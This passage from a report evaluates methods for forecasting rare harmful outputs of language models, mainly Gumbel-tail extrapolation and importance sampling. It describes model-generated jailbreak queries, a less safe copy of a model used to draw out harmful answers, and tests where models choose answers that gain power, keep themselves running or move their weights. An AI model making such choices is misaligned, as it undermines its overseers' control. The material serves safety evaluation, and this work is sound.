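| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.0022 | 840 |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 0.017 | 370 |
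| 1 million | 2.73 | 0.065 | 110 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The total over all queries is about 1,330. It comes from the mean elicitation probability, which is the area under the curve when the rarity u = 1/n runs from 0 to 1:

p̄ = ∫₀¹ e^(−31.1 × u^0.176) du ≈ 0.00000133

This assumes the line holds even for ordinary queries, where the developer could use measured values instead. The assumption makes little difference here, because the least risky 99% of queries contribute only about 6 of the 1,330.

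About 1,220 of the 1,330 harmful outputs, or 92%, come from queries rarer than one in 1,000. The developer's test contained about one such query, so nearly the whole count depends on the extrapolated part of the line. Queries between one in 1,000 and one in a million account for roughly 1,100 of the outputs, because anything rarer is too scarce to add much even at a high elicitation probability. Forecasting the expected count at a billion queries therefore depends mainly on extrapolating about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while forecasting the single worst query depends on all six.

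The projection of 1,300 harmful outputs per billion queries is also far below what a clean test alone could establish. If the developer had sampled one output for each of the 1,000 queries, the test would have produced no harmful outputs about 99.9% of the time, and the rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3 million per billion. The projection is lower because it uses the elicitation probabilities and assumes a straight line, so its precision is false if that assumption is wrong.

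### Three forecasts from one curve

Worst-query risk is the simplest to read off the curve. Jones and colleagues forecast it as Q(n), which in the example is 0.065 for a million queries and 0.45 for a billion. But the true maximum is random, and Q(n) is only a typical value. Each query has a 1/n chance of reaching Q(n), so the chance that at least one of n queries reaches it is about 63%. In the example, even if the curve were known perfectly, about 5% of million-query deployments would include a query with an elicitation probability of at least 0.20, about three times the forecast.

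To estimate behavior frequency, the developer chooses a threshold τ and finds the n′ at which Q(n′) = τ. The frequency is 1/n′. With τ = 0.1, n′ is about 2.6 million, so a billion queries would include about 380 that produce the harmful output more than a tenth of the time. With τ = 0.5, n′ is about 2.4 billion, so a billion queries would probably include none that produce it more than half the time.

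Aggregate risk depends on every query, so Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For each of n simulated queries, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and treat it as a percentile. If the percentile is below 1 − 1/m, they use the corresponding elicitation probability measured on the evaluation set. Otherwise, they use the forecast value. They then put the n values into the formula for aggregate risk.

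With m = 1,000, the program uses the extended line for only one simulated query in a thousand, but those queries account for most of the risk. In the invented example, aggregate risk is about 12% at 100,000 queries and 74% at a million. At a million queries, the worst single query is forecast to have a 0.065 probability of producing a harmful output. An attacker who sent all million would probably get at least one harmful output without having found any wording that works reliably.

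### What is proved and what is assumed

The theorem about maxima applies to any distribution with a stable limit, but it doesn't determine which of the three families describes a language model's elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues need the family to be Gumbel, and they justify assuming so by analogy with training.

Researchers who train language models have found that the logarithm of a model's average loss on unseen text falls in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power or training data increases. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the correct text, so it corresponds to −ln p. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through n queries for the highest elicitation probability is also a kind of optimization, with each additional query acting like another training step. If the same pattern holds, then

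−ln(−ln max p) ≈ a × ln n + b

where a and b are constants of this new line. That is the behavior of a Gumbel tail. The analogy is loose, because each training step improves on the results of the earlier ones, while each randomly drawn query starts afresh. Jones and colleagues offer it as intuition, and they add that many distributions have maxima that approach a Gumbel without any such relationship.

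But a Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line over the range a developer needs. The normal distribution has a Gumbel limit, yet the logarithm of its tail is curved. According to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that the maximum of normal draws approaches the Gumbel extremely slowly, and for numerical work they preferred an approximation from another of the three families.

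Long extrapolations make this worse. The theorem guarantees accuracy as the sample grows if the developer extends the tail by a fixed factor, but not if the extension is itself enormous. De Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, calls the limit alone "of limited value" for values far beyond the data. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means cubing the number of queries. De Valk shows that an exponential tail stays accurate over such a range only if the one-in-n value grows roughly in proportion to ln n. For a normal distribution, it grows only like the square root of ln n, so an exponential tail fitted to moderately rare values overshoots the rarer ones.

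The straight line is therefore an empirical claim about language models, supported by plots and forecasts on sets of up to 100,000 queries. It may hold for some harmful behaviors and not others. Jones and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method could test which of the three families fits each case and add uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

The method also needs an evaluation set that contains the dangerous kinds of queries found in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this is not enough, because a dangerous kind of query can be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. For Model A from the first section, for example, one query in 10,000 is dangerous, so a test of 1,000 queries would usually contain none of the dangerous ones. The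 ten highest scores would then all be equal, leaving no upward trend to extend, and the projection would stay at one in a billion for any deployment volume.

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their forecast to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature deeper down. The comparison also shows how the forecast could fail. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly even temperature and a sharp drop below it, which no number of readings from the upper layer would reveal.

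### The log-normal baseline

To check whether concentrating on the tail helps, Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler log-normal method that uses every test query. The log-normal method fits a normal distribution to all m scores using their mean and standard deviation. It forecasts worst-query risk by taking the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution and converting it back to a probability. To forecast aggregate risk, it simulates queries by drawing from the same distribution.

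The name "log-normal" refers to −ln p, which is log-normal when ψ is normal. In Biroli's log-normal model for Best-of-N attacks, the elicitation probability p itself is log-normal.

A fit to all the scores is less noisy than a fit to the ten highest, but it depends mostly on typical queries, which may reveal little about the extremes. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (AidanGoth, 2023) gives human height as an example. Heights follow a normal distribution closely only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, so a forecaster who assumes normality throughout will underestimate the heights of the tallest people.

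Under the Gumbel-tail method, each tenfold increase in n raises the score by the same amount, whereas under a normal distribution the increases shrink. In a normal distribution, the one-in-1,000 value lies 0.76 standard deviations above the one-in-100 value, but the one-in-a-million value lies only 0.49 above the one-in-100,000 value. In the invented example, a normal distribution through the two measured points would give a Q(n) of 0.14 at a billion queries, compared with 0.45 on the Gumbel-tail method's straight line. The straight line came closer to the measured outcome in most of the tests by Jones and colleagues.

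The log-normal method also has a practical drawback, since it needs a score for every query. When a developer estimates p by sampling and none of a query's outputs are harmful, the estimate is zero and the score is minus infinity. Jones and colleagues could not run this baseline in their sampling experiment because too many queries had produced no harmful outputs. The Gumbel-tail method needs only the ten highest scores. For topics where fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful output after 100 samples each, Jones and colleagues increased the number of samples to 500 per query. They also suggest that a developer could save computation by no longer sampling from queries unlikely to end up among the ten highest.

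## How accurate Anthropic's forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their straight-line forecasts by making them from a small set of queries and then measuring a much larger set. They wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to help with any request turned each question into 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They discarded queries that already contained a keyword from the answer, since an attacker would not know it yet. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

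For each question and model, Anthropic divided the queries into as many separate pairs of sets as possible. Each pair had an evaluation set of m queries, from 100 to 1,000, and a simulated deployment of n queries, from 10,000 to 90,000. Anthropic compared the forecast from the evaluation set with the highest elicitation probability in the simulated deployment. When n is 50,000 or more, a pool of 100,000 queries holds only one pair. With 19 questions and four models, that leaves at most 76 forecasts for each such combination of m and n, and the errors for the same question on related models are probably correlated.

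Jones and colleagues measured harm differently across tests. For worst-query risk and aggregate risk, they used the exact-sentence probability described in the previous section. Its values are so small that hardly any query would cross a threshold like 0.5, so they used the keyword probability for behavior frequency. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole outputs.

In another experiment, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive, by combining 21 fields of work with 15 tones and several levels of detail. Under each prompt, they gave an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers. The misaligned answer to each of the 107 questions gave the model more power, kept it running, or moved its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or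 other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned answer, and n is the number of system prompts.

The table gives the mean log errors, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Test | Forecast quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, one exact sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse, keyword | Behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
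| Misuse, one exact sentence | Aggregate risk (m = 1,000) | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misuse, sampled outputs | Worst-query risk | 0.17 | not run |
| Misuse, sampled outputs | Behavior frequency | 0.76 | not run |
| Misaligned choice, single questions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice, sets of ten questions | Worst-query risk | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned choice, single questions | Behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

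The Gumbel-tail method has the lower error wherever both methods ran. Comparing rows is less useful, because the same mistake in the elicitation score produces a larger log error at smaller probabilities. Suppose the forecast score is 0.1 too low. If the true probability is 0.5, the forecast is 0.465, a log error of 0.03. If the true probability is one in 10²⁰, the forecast is about 130 times too low, a log error of 2.1. A whole sentence that the model would normally refuse to write can easily be that improbable, but an answer to a two-choice question rarely is.

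Absolute errors can make poor forecasts of rare events look accurate. In the worst-query misuse tests, the average difference between forecast and measured probabilities was below 0.02, but this mostly reflects how small the probabilities were. A forecast of one in a billion for a query with a true probability of one in a thousand is off by only about 0.001.

### Worst-query risk: an average error of a factor of 47

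A mean log error of 1.67 is a factor of 47, and 2.37 is a factor of 235. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The mean can still be 1.67 because a few very large misses dominate it. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 72% had log errors between 0 and 1, so the other 28% must have averaged between 3.4 and 6.0. Those forecasts were therefore wrong by an average factor of between 2,500 and a million.

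A developer who makes a single forecast has roughly a 72% chance of getting a usable number and a 28% chance of getting a badly wrong one. The method gives no error bars, so the developer cannot tell from the output which one they have. The randomness of the maximum itself is unlikely to explain errors this large.

The paper's introduction gives a better figure, with 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten when the risk at 90,000 queries was predicted from 900. In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues quote the 86% and leave out the 72%. They do not list 900 among their evaluation sizes. The nearest setting they list, m = 1,000 and n = 90,000, had a mean log error of 1.21, or a factor of 16, and was one of the most favorable. Averaged over the evaluation sizes, the log error was 1.28 at n = 90,000 and between 1.6 and 1.9 at every smaller n.

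Oddly, the Gumbel-tail method's longest forecasts were its most accurate. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as n grows, and the log-normal errors do increase, but the Gumbel-tail errors rise only slightly up to n = 60,000 and then fall. With at most 76 forecasts behind each figure, a few more or fewer large misses could produce this pattern. The tests therefore show little about how quickly the method's accuracy falls as forecasts get longer, which a developer would need to know before extending the line to a billion queries.

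The size of the evaluation set had a clearer effect. Averaged over n, the Gumbel-tail log error fell from 2.02 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.34 with 1,000, while the log-normal error fell only from 2.41 to 2.33. Jones and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. With only 100 queries, the Gumbel-tail method had little advantage. The log-normal method was more accurate in only one of the 36 combinations, m = 100 and n = 10,000, and the difference was slight (2.10 against 2.15).

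### Which way the forecasts were wrong

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it in half. The log-normal method's underestimates also tended to be larger.

The 34% is partly due to an upward bias that Schwarzer and Niekum identified in the fitted line. In a later test, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grows with the length of the forecast.

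### Behavior frequency and aggregate risk

For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance and set thresholds τ between 0.1 and 0.9. They made a forecast only if the fraction of queries above the threshold was less than 1/m, so that an evaluation of m queries would be expected to contain fewer than one. The Gumbel-tail forecasts had a log error of 0.84 with 100 evaluation queries and 0.76 with 1,000, meaning they were off by a factor of about six to seven. The log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

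The gap is much wider here than for worst-query risk. In the invented example from the previous section, the straight line gives a worst-query risk of 0.45 at a billion queries and the normal curve through the same two points gives 0.14, only about a factor of three apart. But the straight line reaches a probability of 0.5 at one query in 2.4 billion, while the normal curve reaches it at about one in a quadrillion. Because the normal curve flattens as n grows, a small shortfall in the score at a given n becomes a much larger shortfall in the frequency.

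The log-normal method may also have done worse with more data because it assumes the wrong distribution shape. A larger evaluation set gives more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation but does not correct the shape. The forecasts at m = 1,000 also concerned rarer behaviors than those at m = 100, so the normal curve had to be extrapolated further.

Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from all the random evaluation sets on a log scale, which halved the Gumbel-tail error to about 0.4. Roughly half of a single forecast's error therefore came from which queries happened to be in its evaluation set. A developer cannot get this improvement from one small test, because the 1,000 random sets of 1,000 queries together contain nearly the whole pool of 100,000.

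The aggregate-risk test went up to n = 500,000, five times the number of queries available, so Jones and colleagues sampled from the pool with replacement. At m = 1,000, the Gumbel-tail log error rose from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000, and the log-normal error rose from 2.31 to 2.69. The paper also describes forecasts from 100 queries, but its appendix gives no errors for them.

Resampling cannot produce a query riskier than the riskiest one in the pool. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this "slightly underestimates" the true aggregate risk beyond 100,000 queries. The size of the underestimate depends on how much of the risk comes from rare queries. In the invented example, queries rarer than one in 100,000 account for 370 of 1,330 expected harmful outputs, or 28%, and a pool of 100,000 would contain only about one of them. The resampled results are good evidence that the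 calculation is accurate when the same kinds of queries recur, but they provide no evidence about the rarer queries that a deployment of 500,000 would contain.

### Sampling whole outputs

To test Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 10,000 queries, some with a harder method that required each query to contain the original question, and sampled at least 100 outputs for each query. They excluded substances for which a small preliminary test had already found a query with an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more, since a developer would not need a forecast for those.

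Many of the resulting curves were roughly straight for large n. For worst-query risk, the log error was 0.17. Jones and colleagues give the absolute error as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The larger number is close to the log error, so it may be a copying mistake. Both are lower than the absolute error of 0.29 from the simplest alternative, which assumes that the highest elicitation probability in deployment will equal the highest one in the test. That method's log error was 0.47.

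The most important cases are those in which no query in the evaluation set exceeded 0.5 but some query in the simulated deployment did. In these cases, the forecast's absolute error was 0.16, compared with 0.57 for the simple assumption, and the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of them. Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when the measured risk stayed below it. Since the method tends to overestimate, a developer would want to know this false-alarm rate before acting on a warning.

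This test is the most realistic of the misuse experiments, but also the shortest, with n no higher than 10,000. Counting keywords is a crude way to grade, because a refusal that mentioned the keyword would count as harmful and correct instructions that avoided it would not.

### Misaligned choices

On single two-choice questions, the Gumbel-tail method forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer with an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Anthropic's summary describes the error as 2.5 times lower. The comparison includes questions on which some system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed the probability above 0.5. These questions are easier to forecast because the probability has less room to rise.

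On the questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had exceeded 0.5, the Gumbel-tail error was 0.14 and the log-normal error was 0.18. These are the questions a developer would want forecasts for, and the Gumbel-tail error on them was nearly three times its overall average and only about a fifth lower than the log-normal error.

Jones and colleagues also drew random sets of ten questions about the same kind of behavior and scored each system prompt by the mean, geometric mean or minimum probability of the misaligned answers across the set. The two methods performed similarly on these scores. The Gumbel-tail method had a higher absolute error (0.07 against 0.06) but a lower log error (0.10 against 0.14). One possible reason is that averaging over ten questions smooths out the extremes, which gives a tail method less of an advantage.

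The log-normal method still underestimated far more often than the Gumbel-tail method, in about 80% of cases against 22% on the sets of questions, and about 90% against 24% on single questions. The gap was again large for behavior frequency, at 1.05 against 4.10. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions are synthetic and that a model's choice between two written options may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

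### Choosing how to spend a testing budget

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues asked whether the forecasts could help a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, choose between two models for writing attacks. Each query from the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much as one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red-teamer saw up to 1,000 queries from each model and then had to spend the rest of the budget on one model to try to find the single riskiest query.

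The forecasts correctly identified the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two outcomes differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, but Jones and colleagues give no comparable baseline for those cases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the forecast. In one example, Sonnet's queries were riskier and their risk rose faster with n, but the forecast correctly showed that ten times as many Haiku queries would include a riskier one.

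The task is more forgiving than forecasting a release risk, because an overestimate that affects both models equally cancels out.

### What the tests left out

All the misuse queries for a given substance came from a single model given one or two instructions. Real users are more varied, and some invent new kinds of attack, copy attacks from websites or change their approach after each refusal. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive and say the only difference they studied between evaluation and deployment queries was their number.

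The way the queries were generated could make the straight line look more dependable than it is. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the scaling law may reflect how harmfulness varies among a dataset's prompts more than it reflects the model's output distribution. If so, queries that one model generates from one instruction might well have a smooth tail, while queries from millions of people might contain rare clusters that break it. The tests on four models cannot rule this out, since all four were tested on queries from the same generator.

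The longest worst-query forecasts extrapolated from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues kept to this range because checking a forecast for a real deployment would require generating millions to billions of queries. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind Anthropic's current ones.

### Tests by others since

Schwarzer and Niekum ran the closest thing to an independent replication. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without further training. They could not repeat the misuse tests because that would have meant releasing material that could help people cause harm.

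For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 evaluation prompts, the measured probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. This error did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

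Errors of this size are in line with the average factor of 47 in the original misuse tests, but most of the original errors were overestimates. Part of the difference may come from the small evaluation set. If Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the ten highest scores, as in their main experiments, it covered almost a quarter of the 44 prompts, which is too large a share to count as a tail. The factors are also larger than a typical error because they come from each model's worst deployment size.

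A separate analysis in the same paper suggests that whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the size of the evaluation set. Using a similar set of real prompts and one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation set. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average forecast was too low by about as much as the score would rise if n grew twelvefold. With 5,000, it was nearly right. With 25,000, it was too high by about as much as the score would rise if n grew thirtyfold. They suspect that the scores level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising, but their checks did not settle the question. If this pattern is general, developers could not assume that the method would overestimate on real queries as it did on synthetic ones.

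Other researchers have built on the method without testing it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, cite the forecasts as a reason to measure rare behaviors, but they estimate the probabilities with a different method, on artificial prompts that they say do not represent deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its more precise elicitation probabilities in the forecast, and Angell and colleagues ran their own extreme-value test on unseen queries.

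No published study appears to have compared one of these forecasts with the outcome at a real deployment volume. A developer with access to its own traffic could make this comparison by forecasting from a beta test and then measuring elicitation probabilities on a large sample of queries after release. Jones and colleagues propose something similar but have not reported trying it. In their proposal, a developer would track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and keep refitting the line to estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk.

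## Measuring probabilities too small to count directly

The Gumbel-tail method starts from the elicitation probabilities of the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation set. A developer can estimate these by sampling k outputs for each query and counting the harmful ones, but the smallest nonzero estimate this can give is 1/k. If the true probabilities of two queries are one in a thousand and one in a billion, sampling 100 outputs from each will usually give an estimate of zero for both.

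In the invented example used for the tail fit, the ten riskiest of 1,000 queries had elicitation probabilities between one in a million and one in 10,000. If the developer sampled 100 outputs for each, it would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one harmful output, so it would almost certainly have no data to fit a line to.

Sampling more outputs improves the estimate only slowly. The relative standard error of a count is about 1/√(kp), where k is the number of sampled outputs and p is the probability that an output is harmful, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs. At p = 0.0001, that means sampling a million outputs for one query and a billion for an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, which is as large as the deployment the developer wanted to forecast. Even 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, an apparent rate of 0.1%, are consistent with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

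The tail fit can tolerate rough estimates because the elicitation score takes the logarithm of p twice. In the invented example, the forecast worst-query risk at a billion queries would rise from 0.45 to 0.48 if every estimate were 30% too high, and to 0.72 if every estimate were ten times too high. The fit cannot use an estimate of zero, however. Jones and colleagues avoided zeros in their main tests by computing the exact probability of one chosen sentence.

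### Rare outputs over random inputs

Much of the work on this problem for language models starts from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. Wu and Hilton estimate the share of random inputs to which a model responds with one particular word. The model always outputs its most likely next word, so only the input is random. In this report's terms, that share is closer to a behavior frequency than to an elicitation probability.

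Wu and Hilton used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each output word appeared, then picked words with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these words even once. The reference frequencies are rough for the rarest words, since a one-in-a-billion word would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

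They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target word is much more common, and then corrects the estimate for the change. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, none of which has to produce the target word. It then fits a probability distribution to the numbers the model computes just before choosing its output, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the word.

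The best version of activation extrapolation splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 samples yield over four billion synthetic combinations. The assumption is doubtful because, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, language-model activations contain outliers that make uncorrelated parts far from independent, which mostly leads the method to overestimate the probability of rare events.

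Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true value p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This score penalizes underestimates more heavily, which suits safety work: an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The score is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often produced zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore passed all estimates through a correction formula fitted using the true frequencies of other words. A developer without known frequencies could not fit this formula, so the raw estimates would be less useful than the published scores suggest.

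In its post about the paper, ARC nevertheless prefers activation extrapolation as a research direction, because importance sampling works only if someone can find examples of the rare event. ARC's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but calculating how often each code appears is easy because the codes are effectively random. Importance sampling would have the same problem with a model that misbehaves only on a trigger no tester can guess.

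Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-word outputs are unrealistic, because a developer worried about one particular word could filter it out. A harmful answer runs to hundreds of words and can take many forms.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They held the query fixed and estimated the probability that the model's sampled output is harmful, which is the elicitation probability the tail fit requires.

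Their case for doing so rests on the experiment described in the first section, in which Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output to 74.0% of the requests after 10,000 tries at each. Angell and colleagues also counted after 100 outputs each on a subset of 100 requests, and only 11 of them had drawn a harmful output. A developer who stopped there would have estimated a probability of zero for the other 89, though the model would probably answer most of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries.

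Importance sampling replaces the target model with a proposal model that produces harmful outputs more often. Let t(y) be the probability that the target model writes output y, let s(y) be the probability that the proposal model writes it, and let h(y) be 1 if the grader flags y and 0 otherwise. The developer samples k outputs from the proposal model and computes

estimate of p(x) = (1/k) × Σ [t(yᵢ)/s(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

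The weight, t/s, removes the exaggeration, so an output that the proposal model writes 500 times as often as the target model counts for only 1/500. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true p(x), provided that the proposal model can write every harmful output that the target model can.

Suppose a model refuses a query 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of two harmful answers, A or B. The true probability of eliciting a harmful answer is then 0.001.

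| Output | Target model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.8 |

With the balanced proposal, a sample of 100 outputs might contain 52 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 52 × 0.002/100 = 0.00104. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 outputs to be as precise.

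The lopsided proposal produces harmful outputs just as often, but nearly all of them are A. About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 contains no B, and the estimate is about 0.0002, five times too low. If one B appears, the estimate jumps to about 0.008, eight times too high. The average over many samples is still correct, but a developer takes only one. The usual sample would contain about 50 harmful outputs with identical weights, so it would look precise, and the developer could not tell from it that B was missing.

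Balance is harder to achieve with real answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If the target model gives each word 5% more probability than the proposal model does, a 200-word answer has a weight of about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by adjusting the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then bring it closer to the target in two ways. They blend the two models' probabilities for each word, and they use the altered model only for the opening of an answer and the original model for the rest, so that the ratios for all later words are exactly 1. They search over these settings on 10% of the queries to find the combination closest to an ideal proposal, which would generate only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target model. They use the chosen settings for every query.

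### How accurate the estimates are

With 1,000 outputs per query from the proposal model, most estimates closely matched those from 10,000 outputs of the target model. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer outputs overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They found a similar benefit for two faults that can occur without a harmful request, which are flattering the user by agreeing too readily and inventing facts. In these tests, on 20 questions per fault and two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

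These comparisons cover only probabilities large enough to count, because Angell and colleagues left out queries for which 10,000 outputs contained nothing harmful and so gave no reference value. The method also returns much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. No one has checked estimates this small, and they may well be too low. If the proposal model found only an unnatural route to a harmful answer, the estimate would consist entirely of that route's tiny weight, as with answer A in the lopsided example.

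Importance sampling also doesn't correct grader errors, and reweighting can magnify them. In the worked example, a refusal has a weight of 2, so one wrongly flagged refusal among 1,000 outputs adds 0.002 to the estimate, twice the true probability.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) reported larger errors for the method than the close agreement in the original paper would suggest. With 1,024 outputs on Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation requests, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. Errors of this size would barely affect a tail fit.

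However, the re-run was probably not a fair test of importance sampling, which can help only if the proposal model produces harmful outputs more often than the target model. For disinformation, 2.3% of the proposal model's outputs were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target model's when sampled directly. Harmful outputs were also not very rare. At a true rate of 2.6%, plain sampling of 1,024 outputs would find about 27 harmful ones, with a relative standard error of roughly 19%.

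### Rewordings and unseen queries

The saving let Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities for all 7,725 harmless-looking rewordings from the first section. They then checked the riskiest ones by ordinary sampling. In 100 outputs per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some harmless-looking rewordings therefore do draw harmful answers more often, though comparing one wording with the riskiest of 25 would favor the rewordings even if the original were typical of them.

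Angell and colleagues also tried a forecast of their own. They asked how likely it is that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below the threshold, and the new queries come from the same distribution, the answer is

P(worst-query risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

To test the formula, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment, and plotted the forecast against the outcome for a range of thresholds. The curves were close, but the paper does not quantify the error.

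This is a much easier test than those of Jones and colleagues. The simulated deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so deployment contained almost no new requests. The outcomes were apparently importance-sampling estimates too. If so, any error shared by both sets of estimates would cancel out.

Angell and colleagues cite extreme value theory as the basis for such forecasts but state that they do not rely on its limiting distributions. Their formula uses the measured values directly, without extending the tail. For any threshold above the highest value in the evaluation set, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large n becomes. A developer who wants to forecast a billion queries from a thousand would still need to fit a tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the method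 of Jones and colleagues, in place of the single-sentence probabilities, but they did not try it.

### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in their 2026 post, claim to need up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, a larger reduction than Angell and colleagues claim. They also use a less safe copy, a version of the small model Qwen 3 4B without its tendency to refuse. They create a series of intermediate models by blending the scores that the copy and the original give each possible next word, instead of reweighting the copy's outputs. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the copy to 1 for the original.

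Harmful outputs are common near α = 0, so a few samples are enough to measure their rate there. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They fitted that line and extended it to α = 1, which is the original model. For example, if 10% of outputs were harmful at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the rate would fall tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and the estimate for the original model would be about 0.03%.

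The figure of 30 measures something different from Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20. Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests that had drawn no harmful output in 100 samples and divided them into those that produced at least one in 100,000 samples and those that produced none. They measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. A method that overestimated every probability tenfold would separate them just as well. The result shows that the method ranks queries efficiently, which would help a developer choose which ones to examine closely, but it is little evidence of how accurate the probabilities are.

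The post also reports that the method beat importance sampling. But that version of importance sampling sampled directly from the less safe copy, without the blending, switching and search that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

With a good enough proposal model, importance sampling approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. Extrapolating along the line in α will instead converge to a wrong value if the line bends before α reaches 1. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. A developer who used their estimates in a Gumbel-tail forecast would be extrapolating from values that are themselves extrapolated.

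### Rarer events

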